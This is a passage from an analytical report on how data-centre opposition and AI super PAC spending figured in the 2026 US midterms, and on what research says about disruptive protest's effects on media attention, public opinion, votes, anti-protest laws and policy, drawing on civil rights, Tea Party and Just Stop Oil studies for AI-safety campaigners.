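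Democrats won the 2026 midterms in a landslide, taking control of Congress and the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which all have many data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the winners in all three states had taken a hard line on data centres. But CBS News' *exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) attributes the swing to the economic discontent that had helped Donald Trump win in 2024 and now hurt his party.

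The AP Voter Poll, a survey of more than 100,000 voters, supports that explanation. WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026) reports that about 7 in 10 voters under 30 chose the Democrat for the House, after the age group split roughly evenly in the presidential election two years earlier. About 6 in 10 of them said opposing Trump was one reason for their vote. Most voters of all ages said inflation had caused their families at least moderate hardship.

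Individual races are hard to interpret for the same reason. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a member of the president's party, had promised to make the state the centre of AI development, then announced a halt to new data centre permits as opposition grew. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who wanted a moratorium and called his halt a pause "in name only". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that Abbott might have done better had he acted sooner, but probably would still have lost because the margin was so large. Mills notes that Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, also grew more sceptical of data centres before the election, and he won.

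Ohio is better evidence of a real effect. Senator Jon Husted had voted for tax breaks for data centre developers, and his opponent Sherrod Brown attacked him for it and won. Months earlier, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee had warned that data centres were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Republican strategists had no reason to invent that problem. Still, the warning is only evidence that they expected Husted to lose votes over data centres, and we can't tell from it how many he lost.

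Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 American adults. Of those who opposed data centres, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democrat for the House and 25 percent for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with planning to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But Trump had promoted data centres, telling Americans that they should go without one if they wanted to live in "squalor". People who disliked him for other reasons may have come to oppose data centres as a result, which would produce the same pattern in the survey.

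Groups with an interest in the answer have offered their own interpretations. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) covers a poll for the campaign group Climate Power in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, but a party can lead on an issue without winning votes because of it. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology policy group, told Nazzaro and Frazin that the election was a referendum on Trump and the economy and that calling it an AI election was "wish-casting".

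A more convincing test would compare districts with similar incomes, ages and past voting. If data centres affected how people voted, the swing to the Democrats should have been larger in districts where a developer had proposed one nearby than in those without a proposal. Until someone makes that comparison, the safest reading is that the Democrats would probably have won anyway because of the economy and Trump's unpopularity, and that AI and data centres added something to their victory.

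### Local opposition to data centres and fear of AI

Voters showed their views on data centres most clearly in 41 local ballot measures. Mills reports that they approved 27 that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for data centres and other projects. Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes. Other trackers give slightly different totals, partly because some votes were still being counted when they published.

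Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the event Mills covered that there was little gap between Democrats and Republicans in areas that passed restrictions. One would expect this if a referendum lets people act on a view without changing their usual vote. For example, a Republican in Ohio could reject a data centre and vote for Husted on the same day.

Much of the opposition to data centres had nothing to do with losing control of AI. Local critics in PBS News' *how data centers became a major issue in the midterms* complained of noise, falling property values and demands on power and water. In the August survey, when people explained their opposition in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life, 10 percent utility bills and 13 percent a broad distrust of AI or its makers. These shares add up to about 65 percent, the share of respondents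 who opposed a local data centre, so they are probably percentages of all respondents, not only of opponents. If so, about one opponent in five objected mainly to AI or its makers.

The two subjects are still connected. CBS News found that most voters expected AI to do more harm than good, and that these voters were also the ones who opposed data centres. In Buchanan's focus groups, some people called the buildings "soulless" and wondered whether they would increase surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard less about any single harm than about a world "spinning faster" and out of people's control. A data centre may be the only part of the AI industry that a town can vote against, so some general unease probably influences these votes.

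For AI risk advocates, the difference between the two matters most for policy. A company that loses a vote on a data centre in one county can build in the next, and analysts quoted by The Free Press Journal expected projects to move to other states. The computing power available for training AI might then hardly change. That outcome would satisfy a resident worried about her water supply but achieve almost nothing for someone who fears an uncontrollable system. Data centre opponents are committed, but their cause only partly overlaps with AI risk, and a developer could win many of them over with quieter fans and cheaper electricity.

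### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in 2026. Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light national rules that override state laws, and its donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. According to NDTV Profit, Public First said it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won.

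Leading the Future had a higher success rate, with 85 percent of its candidates elected against 59 percent, but many of them were in safe seats. If 40 of the 48 had a 95 percent chance of winning without any help and the other eight had even odds, 42 would be expected to win, one more than did. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Spending on near-certain winners may get the group a hearing afterwards, but their victories don't show that voters want light regulation.

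Results in close races mostly followed the national swing. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans in close races lost, whichever network had supported them. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a strongly Republican state. The nickname may have helped Andrews, but Republicans without such a nickname were also losing elsewhere.

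The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI, came second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. The result is weak evidence that industry money can punish a lawmaker for regulating AI, because Bores had nearly twice as much outside AI money behind him as against him. It is also weak evidence on whether backing AI rules loses votes, because Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, so voters who cared about it had two candidates to choose from.

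Such spending is also meant to frighten lawmakers elsewhere. Sledge traces the method to the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC built up a huge fund in 2024 and used it to punish candidates who favoured strict rules. In the formula's terms, the method aims to convince every other candidate that *b* is large. It seems to have worked poorly in 2026. The campaign against Bores mobilised AI safety advocates. After protests from OpenAI's employees, Brockman also withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, about three times what the network had spent against Bores. Those employees were far fewer than the millions of Americans who tell pollsters they are worried, but they worked for the donor's company.

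The network also could not rely on the politicians it helped. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and backed state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House races, called for federal guardrails. Public opinion probably explains some of this. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, and a politician who has already received the network's help has little reason to argue with them.

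Public First has clearer gains. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws, won seats in the House with its support. But passing a federal law is much harder than electing the people who would write it. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, so 41 senators can block a rule that most of the public supports. Advocates will need votes from some Republican senators, but the exit polls suggest that most Republicans who dislike data centres will keep voting Republican whatever their senators do about AI.

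## How disruptive protest changes attention, opinion and votes

Direct action is protest that interferes with its target, such as a blockade or an occupation, instead of only petitioning or marching. It can put an issue in the news, bring out voters, change what people think of the protesters or their cause, and make more moderate groups look better or worse. It can also provoke backlash, meaning a loss of support or new restrictions on protest. Disruption usually wins attention and makes the protesters unpopular. Its effect on support for the cause is smaller and disputed, and very few researchers have traced its effects as far as a new law.

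### News coverage and what it is about

In December 1962, about 5 percent of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem. By the middle of 1963, a year of mass nonviolent protest, 48 percent did. The share then fell almost as fast. To find out whether protesters cause such swings or only benefit from them, the political scientist Omar Wasow collected almost 275,000 front-page headlines from seven newspapers between 1960 and 1972 and matched them with records of Black-led protests, speeches in Congress and opinion polls.

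His test relied on timing. Knowing how many people protested on Monday improved a forecast of Tuesday's headlines, even when the forecast already used Monday's headlines, as it should if protest drives coverage. Nonviolent protest predicted headlines, speeches in Congress and poll answers about civil rights. Violent protest predicted headlines and speeches about riots, but did not reliably predict more talk of civil rights. These forecasts don't prove that protest caused the attention, because organisers may time a march for a week when the subject is about to be in the news anyway. But the candidates' campaigns are unlikely to explain the results, because public concern about civil rights was flat or falling in the months before presidential elections.

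Wasow also sampled 500 protests and compared the newspaper articles about them. The word "march" was about two and a half times as common in articles about nonviolent protests, and "shot" was about three times as common in articles about violent ones. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because articles about gunfire have to mention shots. Protests where only one side used violence are more informative. When police attacked peaceful protesters, the articles still dealt mainly with rights, but when protesters were violent and police held back, the articles dealt with disorder. Police violence also brought more coverage, while peaceful protests that weren't attacked could go almost unnoticed.

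Nonviolent disruption can get a small group noticed. Just Stop Oil, a British group, blocked roads and interrupted sports events from 2022 to 2025 to demand an end to new licences for oil and gas extraction. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found far more mentions of the group in British print media than of Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. In April 2023, another climate group, Extinction Rebellion, held a lawful march in London with at least a hundred times as many people as Just Stop Oil's largest protest, but Just Stop Oil received more coverage that month.

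Most of that coverage was about the protesters. The database that Berglund and colleagues used filed more of the articles under civil unrest than under any other subject, and only about 14 percent mentioned oil and gas licences. Reporters also gave the activists less room to explain themselves over time. The number of articles in the Guardian, a left-leaning newspaper, that clearly stated what the group wanted fell from 19 of 27 in April 2022 to 2 of 34 in June 2023. When the researchers questioned 250 people that July, 83 percent had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could describe its demand with reasonable accuracy. The sample was not representative, but the gap between those who had heard of the group and those who knew its demand is too wide for that to matter much.

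Just Stop Oil may still have helped to put oil and gas licences on the agenda. Articles mentioning them rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, following a rise in mentions of the group. But ministers were renewing licences that summer and the opposition Labour Party wanted to ban them, which would have made news without any protest. In the months when Just Stop Oil received the most coverage, articles about licences did not increase to match, which suggests that coverage of a protest can displace coverage of the issue behind it.

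### Rain, crowds and votes

Large protests tend to happen where many people already support the cause, so a big rally and a big vote in the same district don't show that the rally won votes. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter*, used the weather to get round this problem. On 15 April 2009, the deadline for American tax returns, the Tea Party movement held its first large national protest against the Obama administration's spending. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies in more than 500 places. Rain keeps people at home, and organisers could not move a rally to avoid it because the date was fixed in advance.

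The researchers compared places that had the same historical chance of rain in April but different weather on the day. Whether it rained was then close to a coin toss, unrelated to how conservative the residents were. In its simplest form, the calculation is

effect of crowd size = (Republican vote where dry − Republican vote where rainy) ÷ (crowd where dry − crowd where rainy).

The study's main estimate is that an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the share of people protesting raised the Republican share of the vote in the 2010 midterms by 1.9 points. In a district with 700,000 residents and 230,000 voters, that would be 700 extra protesters and about 4,400 votes, or roughly six votes for each protester. Invented figures can show how the estimate is calculated. Suppose an extra 0.05 percent of the population protested in dry districts, and Republicans later won 0.95 percentage points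 more of the vote there. Dividing 0.95 by 0.05 gives 19 points of vote share for each extra percentage point of the population protesting, which is the same ratio as in the study.

Each protester can cast only one vote, so the other five of the six must have come from people the protesters later influenced. Places where the rally stayed dry later had more local organisers, more donations to a Tea Party campaign fund and larger rallies the following year. Many local groups began when organisers met for the first time at a rally. Similarly, Freedom Summer volunteers who had more contact with each other were more likely to continue their activism. The rallies also affected Congress. Representatives voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts, and Democratic representatives were more likely to retire where the rally had stayed dry.

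Madestam and colleagues argue that large crowds do more than inform politicians about what voters already want. A crowd that is large only because of sunshine is not evidence of voters' opinions. If politicians had mistaken it for evidence, better information should have corrected them later, but the effect on their votes in Congress did not fade.

Rain may also have spoiled the speeches or kept television crews away, in which case the method attributes to crowd size some effects that belong to the event as a whole. The researchers accept this but argue that the rallies mattered either way. They also repeated the analysis with rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008, and none produced so large an effect. A more serious limitation for anyone planning a blockade is that the Tea Party rallies were lawful and not disruptive, with an average of about 800 people in each county that held one.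 Like Kenny's New Zealand panel, the study also could not detect any reaction that the whole country shared.

Wasow's study includes disruptive and violent protest. He compared counties where at least 90 percent of residents were white, because the overall vote there is a good guide to how white people voted. He counted a county as exposed if a protest took place within 100 miles of it in the two years before a presidential election. For the riots that followed Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968, he also used rainfall in the week after the killing.

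| Protests nearby | How Wasow estimated the effect | Change in Democratic vote share |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent, 1964–1972 | Same counties over time | +1.6 points |
| Violent, 1964–1972 | Same counties over time | −2.2 to −5.4 points |
| Violent, April 1968 | Similar counties compared | −1.6 to −1.8 points |
| Violent, April 1968 | Rainfall | −5.6 to −7.9 points |

Democrats were by then the party of civil rights, so a fall in their vote was a loss for the protesters. The estimates are all in the same direction, but those based on rainfall are three to five times as large as those from comparing similar counties. Rain on other days in April 1968 had no clear effect on the vote, as one would expect if rain mattered only by preventing riots.

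Wasow then simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without that April's riots, using an effect of about 2 points, near the low end of his estimates. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who lost the actual election to Richard Nixon, won about 75 percent of the simulations. This result depends on the assumption that every vote Humphrey recovered would have come from Nixon, narrowing the gap by two votes. Some might have come from George Wallace, a segregationist third candidate.

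Violence does not always lose a movement votes. Ryan Enos and two colleagues found that after a riot in Los Angeles, some voters became more willing to support spending on education. In Stanford Social Innovation Review, Enos cautions against applying the results from 1968 to the present, because racial attitudes have changed and the destruction then was far greater. Wasow notes that his data cover more than 750 violent protests and that a smaller number might have had a different effect, or none. His nonviolent category includes sit-ins that broke the law, so his results are a stronger warning against violence than against disruption.

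### Disliking the protesters and supporting the cause

Many arguments about protest confuse opinions of the protesters with opinions of their cause. A driver stuck behind people who have glued themselves to the road to demand a law on AI may be furious with them without becoming less supportive of the law.

*The activist's dilemma* (2020), by the psychologist Matthew Feinberg and his colleagues Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, is the standard study of the first reaction. It describes six experiments in which people read about protests that varied in how extreme they were, meaning how disruptive or harmful to others they seemed. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to the psychology website Psyciencia. The movements included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when its protesters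 were more extreme. They tended to see blocking a highway or vandalising property as immoral, felt less connected to the people doing it, and so were less willing to identify with the movement.

In an early version of *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, participants read about an invented animal rights group. Average support for the group was 3.07 when its members marched peacefully, 2.60 when they broke the law (by breaking into a testing laboratory, for example) and 2.62 when their tactics were more extreme still. Support fell when the group broke the law, but it didn't fall further when the tactics became more extreme. The early version also found that activists were willing to use such tactics because they expected to gain popular support from them.

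Support for the cause also fell in five of the six experiments. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports a similar result from a later and larger preregistered experiment with 8,001 people in France. Participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, while a control group read about none of these. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the drops were larger for more extreme actions.

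Nylund and colleagues found no evidence that disruptive protest lowered support for the wider climate movement or for climate action, although participants thought worse of activists who blockaded and spray-painted property than of people holding placards at a rally. They ran two experiments, one with 178 Australian psychology students and one with 511 people in Britain, which Anthropocene Magazine describes in *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025).

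Sample size may explain part of the disagreement. If half of the 511 British participants read about each kind of protest, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more. The French experiment, with 8,001 people divided equally among five groups, could detect a difference of about a tenth. A loss of support between those two sizes would show up in the French experiment but could easily go unnoticed in the British one. If this explanation is right, the harm to the cause is real but small, at least in the minutes after somebody reads about a protest.

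Asking people directly how disruptive protest affects their support for a cause exaggerates the harm. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46 percent of Americans said that tactics such as blocking traffic lowered their support for efforts to address climate change, and 13 percent said the tactics raised it. But reminding a random part of the sample about the protests did not shift those people's beliefs about climate change. Republicans were especially likely to report a drop, and many of them may have had little support to lose.

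Polls from Britain, where the protests were real and went on for years, also show little damage to the cause. Social Change Lab commissioned three surveys of about 2,000 people each around Just Stop Oil's first wave of protests in spring 2022 and found no loss of support for climate policies. Berglund and colleagues report that by 2023 only 16 percent of the British public viewed the group favourably, yet 82 percent agreed that climate change was important. Public worry about the climate stayed high throughout the campaign.

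Opinion did turn against Just Stop Oil's actual demand, a ban on new oil and gas licences, for a while. More people supported the ban than opposed it in May 2023, but by July more opposed it, and by February 2025 supporters outnumbered opponents again. Berglund and colleagues attribute the July reversal to the government, which presented new licences as protection against dependence on Russia, and note that mainly Conservative voters changed their minds. They add that few people knew Just Stop Oil was demanding the ban, so the group can hardly have turned them against it.

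That last argument is weaker than it looks. The energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", and a voter did not need to know the group's demand to be put off by the association. An unpopular group can hurt its cause by giving opponents something to compare it with. (Two of the three researchers have belonged to other civil disobedience groups, as they disclose in the paper.)

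### Whether attention makes up for dislike

James Ozden, who has studied Just Stop Oil, objects that experiments like Feinberg's leave out the main purpose of disruption. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, points out that every participant has to read about the protest, whether it is a quiet march or a blockade. Outside the laboratory, most people never hear about the march. The effect on the country is therefore

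change in support = share of the public who hear of the protest × average change among those who hear.

If a march reaches 5 percent of the public and raises support among them by 1 point, national support rises by 0.05 points. A blockade that reaches 80 percent and raises support among them by only 0.2 points adds more, 0.16 points. But if the blockade lowers support by 0.2 points among those who hear of it, national support falls by 0.16 points, and its wider reach makes the loss larger. Ozden's argument holds for public support only if disruption has a small positive effect on the average viewer. The French experiment, which had a control group, found a negative effect.

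Attention can still help if it raises the priority of an issue that people already agree on. In the district of 100,000 voters described earlier, 65 percent favoured an AI rule, 2 percent of those supporters would switch their vote for it, and the candidate who backed it lost a net 1,200 votes. Suppose a blockade turns 2 percent of the district from supporters into opponents, but the publicity means that 3 percent of the remaining supporters would switch instead of 2. The candidate now gains 1,890 votes and loses 2,700, so the net loss falls to 810 even though the rule has become less popular. But if the publicity also means that 12 percent of opponents would switch instead of 10, the net loss grows to 1,350.

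None of these experiments measured how many people would switch their vote, so nobody knows which case is closer to reality. The calculation suits AI better than most issues, because many people are concerned about it but give it low priority. The British polls show little harm from disruption, but they concern a subject on which most people made up their minds long ago. Few people have firm opinions on AI yet, so disruption could do more damage to that cause.

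### When radicals help moderates

A movement's radical groups can raise or lower support for its moderate groups, which is called the radical flank effect. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who first studied the effect systematically, stresses in *Radical Flank Effects* that "radical" is relative and depends on what outsiders consider legitimate, so a group can be radical in one decade and moderate in the next without changing its demands.

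In a 1988 book, Haines tried to measure the effect by tracing the income that seven civil rights organisations received from outside donors, such as foundations, churches, companies and the government, between 1952 and 1970. Income rose for moderate organisations, and after 1965 it fell for the two most radical, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) and the Congress of Racial Equality. Haines concluded that the radicals had made white donors more willing to fund moderate organisations. He saw the same effect in Congress, which met old demands of the moderate organisations when it passed the main civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 during a racial crisis.

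Haines's data are poor. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, notes that Haines had to estimate 46 percent of the income figures or leave them out. Haines also named the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers as groups that drove donors towards moderates, but had no income figures for either. The timing is also a problem, since the moderates' income began to grow in 1957, three years before SNCC existed. Donors may have been responding to the whole movement's growing prominence, in which case they would have given more to the moderates even without a radical flank.

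Experiments avoid that difficulty. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg reported that a radical faction can increase support for a moderate one in the same movement. This is probably because a group that lobbies and petitions looks more reasonable beside one that destroys property. The finding is compatible with that of *The activist's dilemma*, an earlier paper Willer and Feinberg also worked on, because a radical group can lose supporters itself while gaining them for a moderate group.

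Markus Ostarek and colleagues, including Simpson and Ozden, looked for the effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to support and identify with Friends of the Earth more. Chance alone would produce a link this strong less than 1 percent of the time.

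Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) reports that support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent, and presents this as about 2 million new supporters. The fund pays for disruptive protest, so it has an interest in this result. A rise of 3.3 percentage points equals 2 million people only in a population of about 61 million, which is more than the number of adults in Britain. Berglund and colleagues describe the effect as very small.

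Just Stop Oil may not have caused even a small rise. People who followed the news closely that week would have learned more about the motorway blockades and perhaps about climate change in general, which could have warmed them to Friends of the Earth. Everyone in Britain could see the same coverage, so there was no unexposed group for comparison. The second survey took place within about two weeks of the first, too soon to tell whether the new supporters stayed or gave any money.

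The large French experiment had more than five times as many participants as the British one, but reading about extreme protests did not make them more supportive of a moderate climate group. Radical groups can also hurt moderate ones. The Dial's *To the Ends of the Earth* reports that some traditional environmental groups in France fear looking radical by association with Les Soulèvements de la Terre, a confrontational movement against industrial projects. Jon Palais, who co-founded the peaceful group Alternatiba, called that movement's strategy "counterproductive".

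A radical group probably makes a moderate one look better by contrast only if people can tell the two apart. Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for decades before Just Stop Oil existed, and its campaigns were easy to distinguish from motorway blockades. If the moderate group is new, or shares members and a similar name with the radical one, people are more likely to judge them together. Opponents have reason to encourage this, as Shapps did when he tied Labour to Just Stop Oil. No study has yet varied how familiar the moderate group is, so this explanation of why the effect sometimes reverses remains a guess.

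### New laws against protest

Backlash can outlast public annoyance if it leads to legislation. Britain's Public Order Act 2023 made it a crime to "lock on", or attach oneself to a person, an object or land in a way that causes serious disruption. It also criminalised interfering with key national infrastructure such as major roads, gave the police wider powers to search people for protest equipment, and let courts restrict what repeat protesters may do. Berglund and colleagues report that the Conservative government cited Just Stop Oil to justify its anti-protest laws, and that the police used them mainly against that group.

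It is less clear that Just Stop Oil caused the crackdown. An earlier bill with tougher rules on protest was already before Parliament in February 2022, before the group was widely known. In a poll that month, 63 percent of people supported criminalising tactics such as blocking roads, and 35 percent thought the police were not strict enough with protesters, while 16 percent thought they were too strict. Earlier climate groups that blocked roads may have contributed to these views. Other countries were also tightening their protest laws. Berglund and colleagues conclude that Just Stop Oil was possibly, or somewhat, counterproductive in this respect, but add that it would be unfair to blame protesters for their own repression. Their point about blame is reasonable, but a group still has to take the likely reaction into account when it chooses its tactics.

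The public supported harsh punishment more readily for Just Stop Oil than for disruptive protesters in general. When a 2023 survey asked about nonviolent but disruptive protest without naming a group, 29 percent chose prison as the right punishment, 39 percent chose a minor punishment or none, and 25 percent chose something in between, such as a large fine. A year later, a court sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to between four and five years in prison, and most people in a poll approved. The charge was conspiracy to cause a public nuisance, an offence that predates the 2023 Act. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the group's unpopularity seems to have made severe sentences easier to defend.

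In the American South, police violence against peaceful civil rights marchers won them sympathy. The trials of Just Stop Oil's members also brought the group more coverage, but most of the public sided with the court. A prison sentence after a trial looks far more orderly on television than a police attack on a march. The British protesters had also inconvenienced ordinary drivers, whereas the civil rights marchers' most visible opponents were officials whom much of the country disliked.

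A law passed in response to one protest movement can also restrict others. The Public Order Act 2023 applies to all protesters in England and Wales, whatever their cause, and it remained in force after Just Stop Oil ended its disruptive protests in March 2025. AI protesters who locked themselves to an office door in London could be charged with an offence that Parliament created largely with climate activists in mind.

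### Few studies reach policy

Experiments measure what people think a few minutes after reading a short text, usually about a single event, so they cannot show whether a protest changes legislation. The reaction they measure may fade within days or build up over months of similar news. The rainfall studies estimate how real events affected elections, but those events involved hundreds of thousands of people or hundreds of riots. Just Stop Oil is much closer in size to a typical AI protest group, but it is also the case where causation is hardest to establish.

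How representatives voted after the Tea Party rallies is the best evidence here that protest affects lawmakers. But the movement had two advantages. It was pushing Republicans in a direction many already favoured, and it was threatening Democrats in an election year that was bad for their party. Berglund and colleagues cite a similar pattern in research by the sociologist Marco Giugni, who compared protest and policy over time for the American environmental, antinuclear and peace movements. He found that protest rarely changed policy unless public opinion was already favourable and the movement had political allies.

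Climate Emergency Fund also cites work by Olzak and Soule as evidence that environmental protests drew more attention to the environment from American legislators, though attention is a step short of legislation. Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth studied campaigns around the world and found that about 53 percent of nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 percent of violent ones. Part of that gap may exist because people turn to violence where the government is too repressive for anything else to work.

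Just Stop Oil claimed victory when it stopped its protests in 2025, because the new Labour government had adopted a ban on new oil and gas licences in the North Sea. Labour had already promised the ban in opposition, while the Conservatives were using the group's name to attack Labour. Berglund and colleagues judge it impossible to tell whether either party would have taken a different position without Just Stop Oil.

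## What earlier movements won with few activists

Famous movements are a poor guide to what a small protest group can expect, because people mostly remember the movements that won. Most small protests probably resemble Selma less than they resemble a march that the sociologist David Meyer describes in *How to Save the World*. In August 2023, a peace group marched to a factory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that makes components for nuclear weapons. The group's photographs show a couple of dozen people. The march got little attention, and the government did not visibly respond.

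### Counting the failures

Choosing cases by their outcome can make a tactic look more effective than it is. Suppose 100 small groups campaign and ten win, and that nine of the winners and 81 of the 90 losers used blockades. Nine of the 90 groups that used blockades won, as did one of the ten that didn't, so the success rate was 10 percent either way. Someone who studied only the winners would see that nine in ten used blockades and could wrongly credit the tactic. Researchers call choosing cases this way selection on the dependent variable. *Movement Emergence and Success* treats it as the main weakness of a field that has relied heavily on single case studies of major movements.

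The sociologist William Gamson made the best-known attempt to avoid the problem. For a book published in 1975, he studied 53 American "challenging groups" active between 1800 and 1945. Fuller (2005) notes in *What Works?* that Gamson drew them at random from hundreds of such groups, so the sample includes many that hardly anyone remembers.

Gamson used two measures of success, described in *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994). The first, acceptance, meant that a group's opponents came to treat it as a legitimate voice for its members. The second, new advantages, meant that the people it spoke for gained something during the campaign or soon after. A group could win both (full response), neither (collapse), only new advantages (pre-emption) or only acceptance (co-optation). If a government required safety tests for AI but refused to meet the protesters who had demanded them, that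 would be pre-emption, and the protesters should be pleased with it. An invitation to an advisory panel that changed nothing would be co-optation.

Fuller reports that 49 percent of the groups won most or all of the advantages they sought. That rate is surprisingly high for a random sample, but many of the groups were trade unions. A union can win a pay rise from one employer, which is a much smaller victory than a national law.

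Groups with a single demand did better than groups with several, and groups that wanted to replace their opponents usually failed. Centralised groups with formal rules did better than loose ones, and groups that split internally were less likely to succeed. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998) adds the most disputed result, that groups using violence or other disruptive tactics succeeded more often, while groups that suffered violence succeeded less often.

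This doesn't show that disruption caused the success. A group may turn to force because it is already strong, and opponents may attack the groups they expect to beat. Research on strikes found that violent ones did worse than peaceful ones in the United States and Italy, but better in France.

Gamson published his data, so others could check his conclusions with better statistics. *The success of protest groups* (Steedly and Foley, 1979) found that groups threatening to replace or destroy established ones usually failed, while groups with many strong alliances tended to do better than those acting alone. Violence added little to predictions of success. A 1992 reanalysis also found that groups did better if they avoided splits and did not try to displace their opponents.

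Jack Goldstone's reanalysis of 1980 was much more hostile. He found that organisation and tactics had no effect on success, and that national crises mattered instead. An invented example shows how Gamson's pattern could arise even if Goldstone were right. Suppose every group has a 3 percent chance of winning in any ordinary year, whatever it does. A group that lasts five years then wins with a probability of

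1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14 percent,

and one that lasts 20 years wins with a probability of 1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46 percent. Well-organised groups probably last longer, so organisation would seem to cause success even if it only kept a group alive until its luck changed. A war or a depression might raise the chance for everyone in that year. Gamson disputed Goldstone's methods, and the argument was never really settled, but both versions give a small group a reason to avoid collapsing early.

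### Whether small movements do worse

Giugni does not report membership size among the main results of Gamson's study. The clearest comparison is *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010), which reviewed 45 journal articles on 54 movements or organisations. Amenta and colleagues judged that 18 had strong influence on policy or politics, 20 moderate, 12 weak and three none, while one had harmed its own cause. About 70 percent had strong or moderate influence.

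That figure is too optimistic for a small group. Researchers mostly chose large movements, and 22 of the 54 cases came from the Black civil rights and feminist movements. Of the 24 analyses of the labour, Black civil rights and feminist movements, 3 found weak influence or none, compared with 13 of the 30 analyses of other movements, including the one that did harm. Even those smaller movements were prominent enough for a sociologist to write about, and journals may be less willing to publish articles about campaigns that changed nothing.

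Movements also found it easier to get an issue discussed than to get a law passed. In 47 of the 50 cases with a positive effect, the effect depended on something else, such as a friendly party being in power. Amenta and colleagues list four kinds of issue on which movements struggle: those tied to a country's main political divisions, those with a great deal of money or power at stake, military matters, and those on which public opinion is very strong. At least two of these, money and military use, apply to advanced AI.

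Cress and Snow's study of homeless people's organisations comes closer to the situation of a group with few members and little money. According to Fuller's summary, successful organisations either used disruption and had allies on the city council, or avoided disruption in cities that already had an agency for homelessness. Where organisations had both allies and an agency, their tactics made no difference. So disruption seems to help when an official is willing to act but the system is not responding. In a friendlier setting, it can waste effort and drive allies away.

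### The 3.5 percent rule

Campaigners who want a mass movement often cite the "3.5 percent rule", which comes from the research on nonviolent campaigns by Chenoweth and Stephan. According to the rule, no government has withstood a challenge in which 3.5 percent of the population took part at the campaign's peak. In the United States, with about 342 million people, that would be

0.035 × 342 million ≈ 12 million people.

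The Tea Party rallies of 2009, which measurably shifted votes, drew at most 810,000, or about a quarter of one percent of the population.

Chenoweth and Stephan derived the rule from campaigns to topple a government or win independence, so it does not describe campaigns for new regulations. A campaign of the kind they studied can succeed when soldiers and officials stop obeying orders, which a huge crowd may persuade them to do. A bill on AI safety needs votes from legislators, who can keep working while millions march outside. In *The 3.5% fallacy* (Politics Outdoors, 2025), David Meyer doubts that findings about authoritarian governments apply to people seeking a policy change in a fairly stable democracy.

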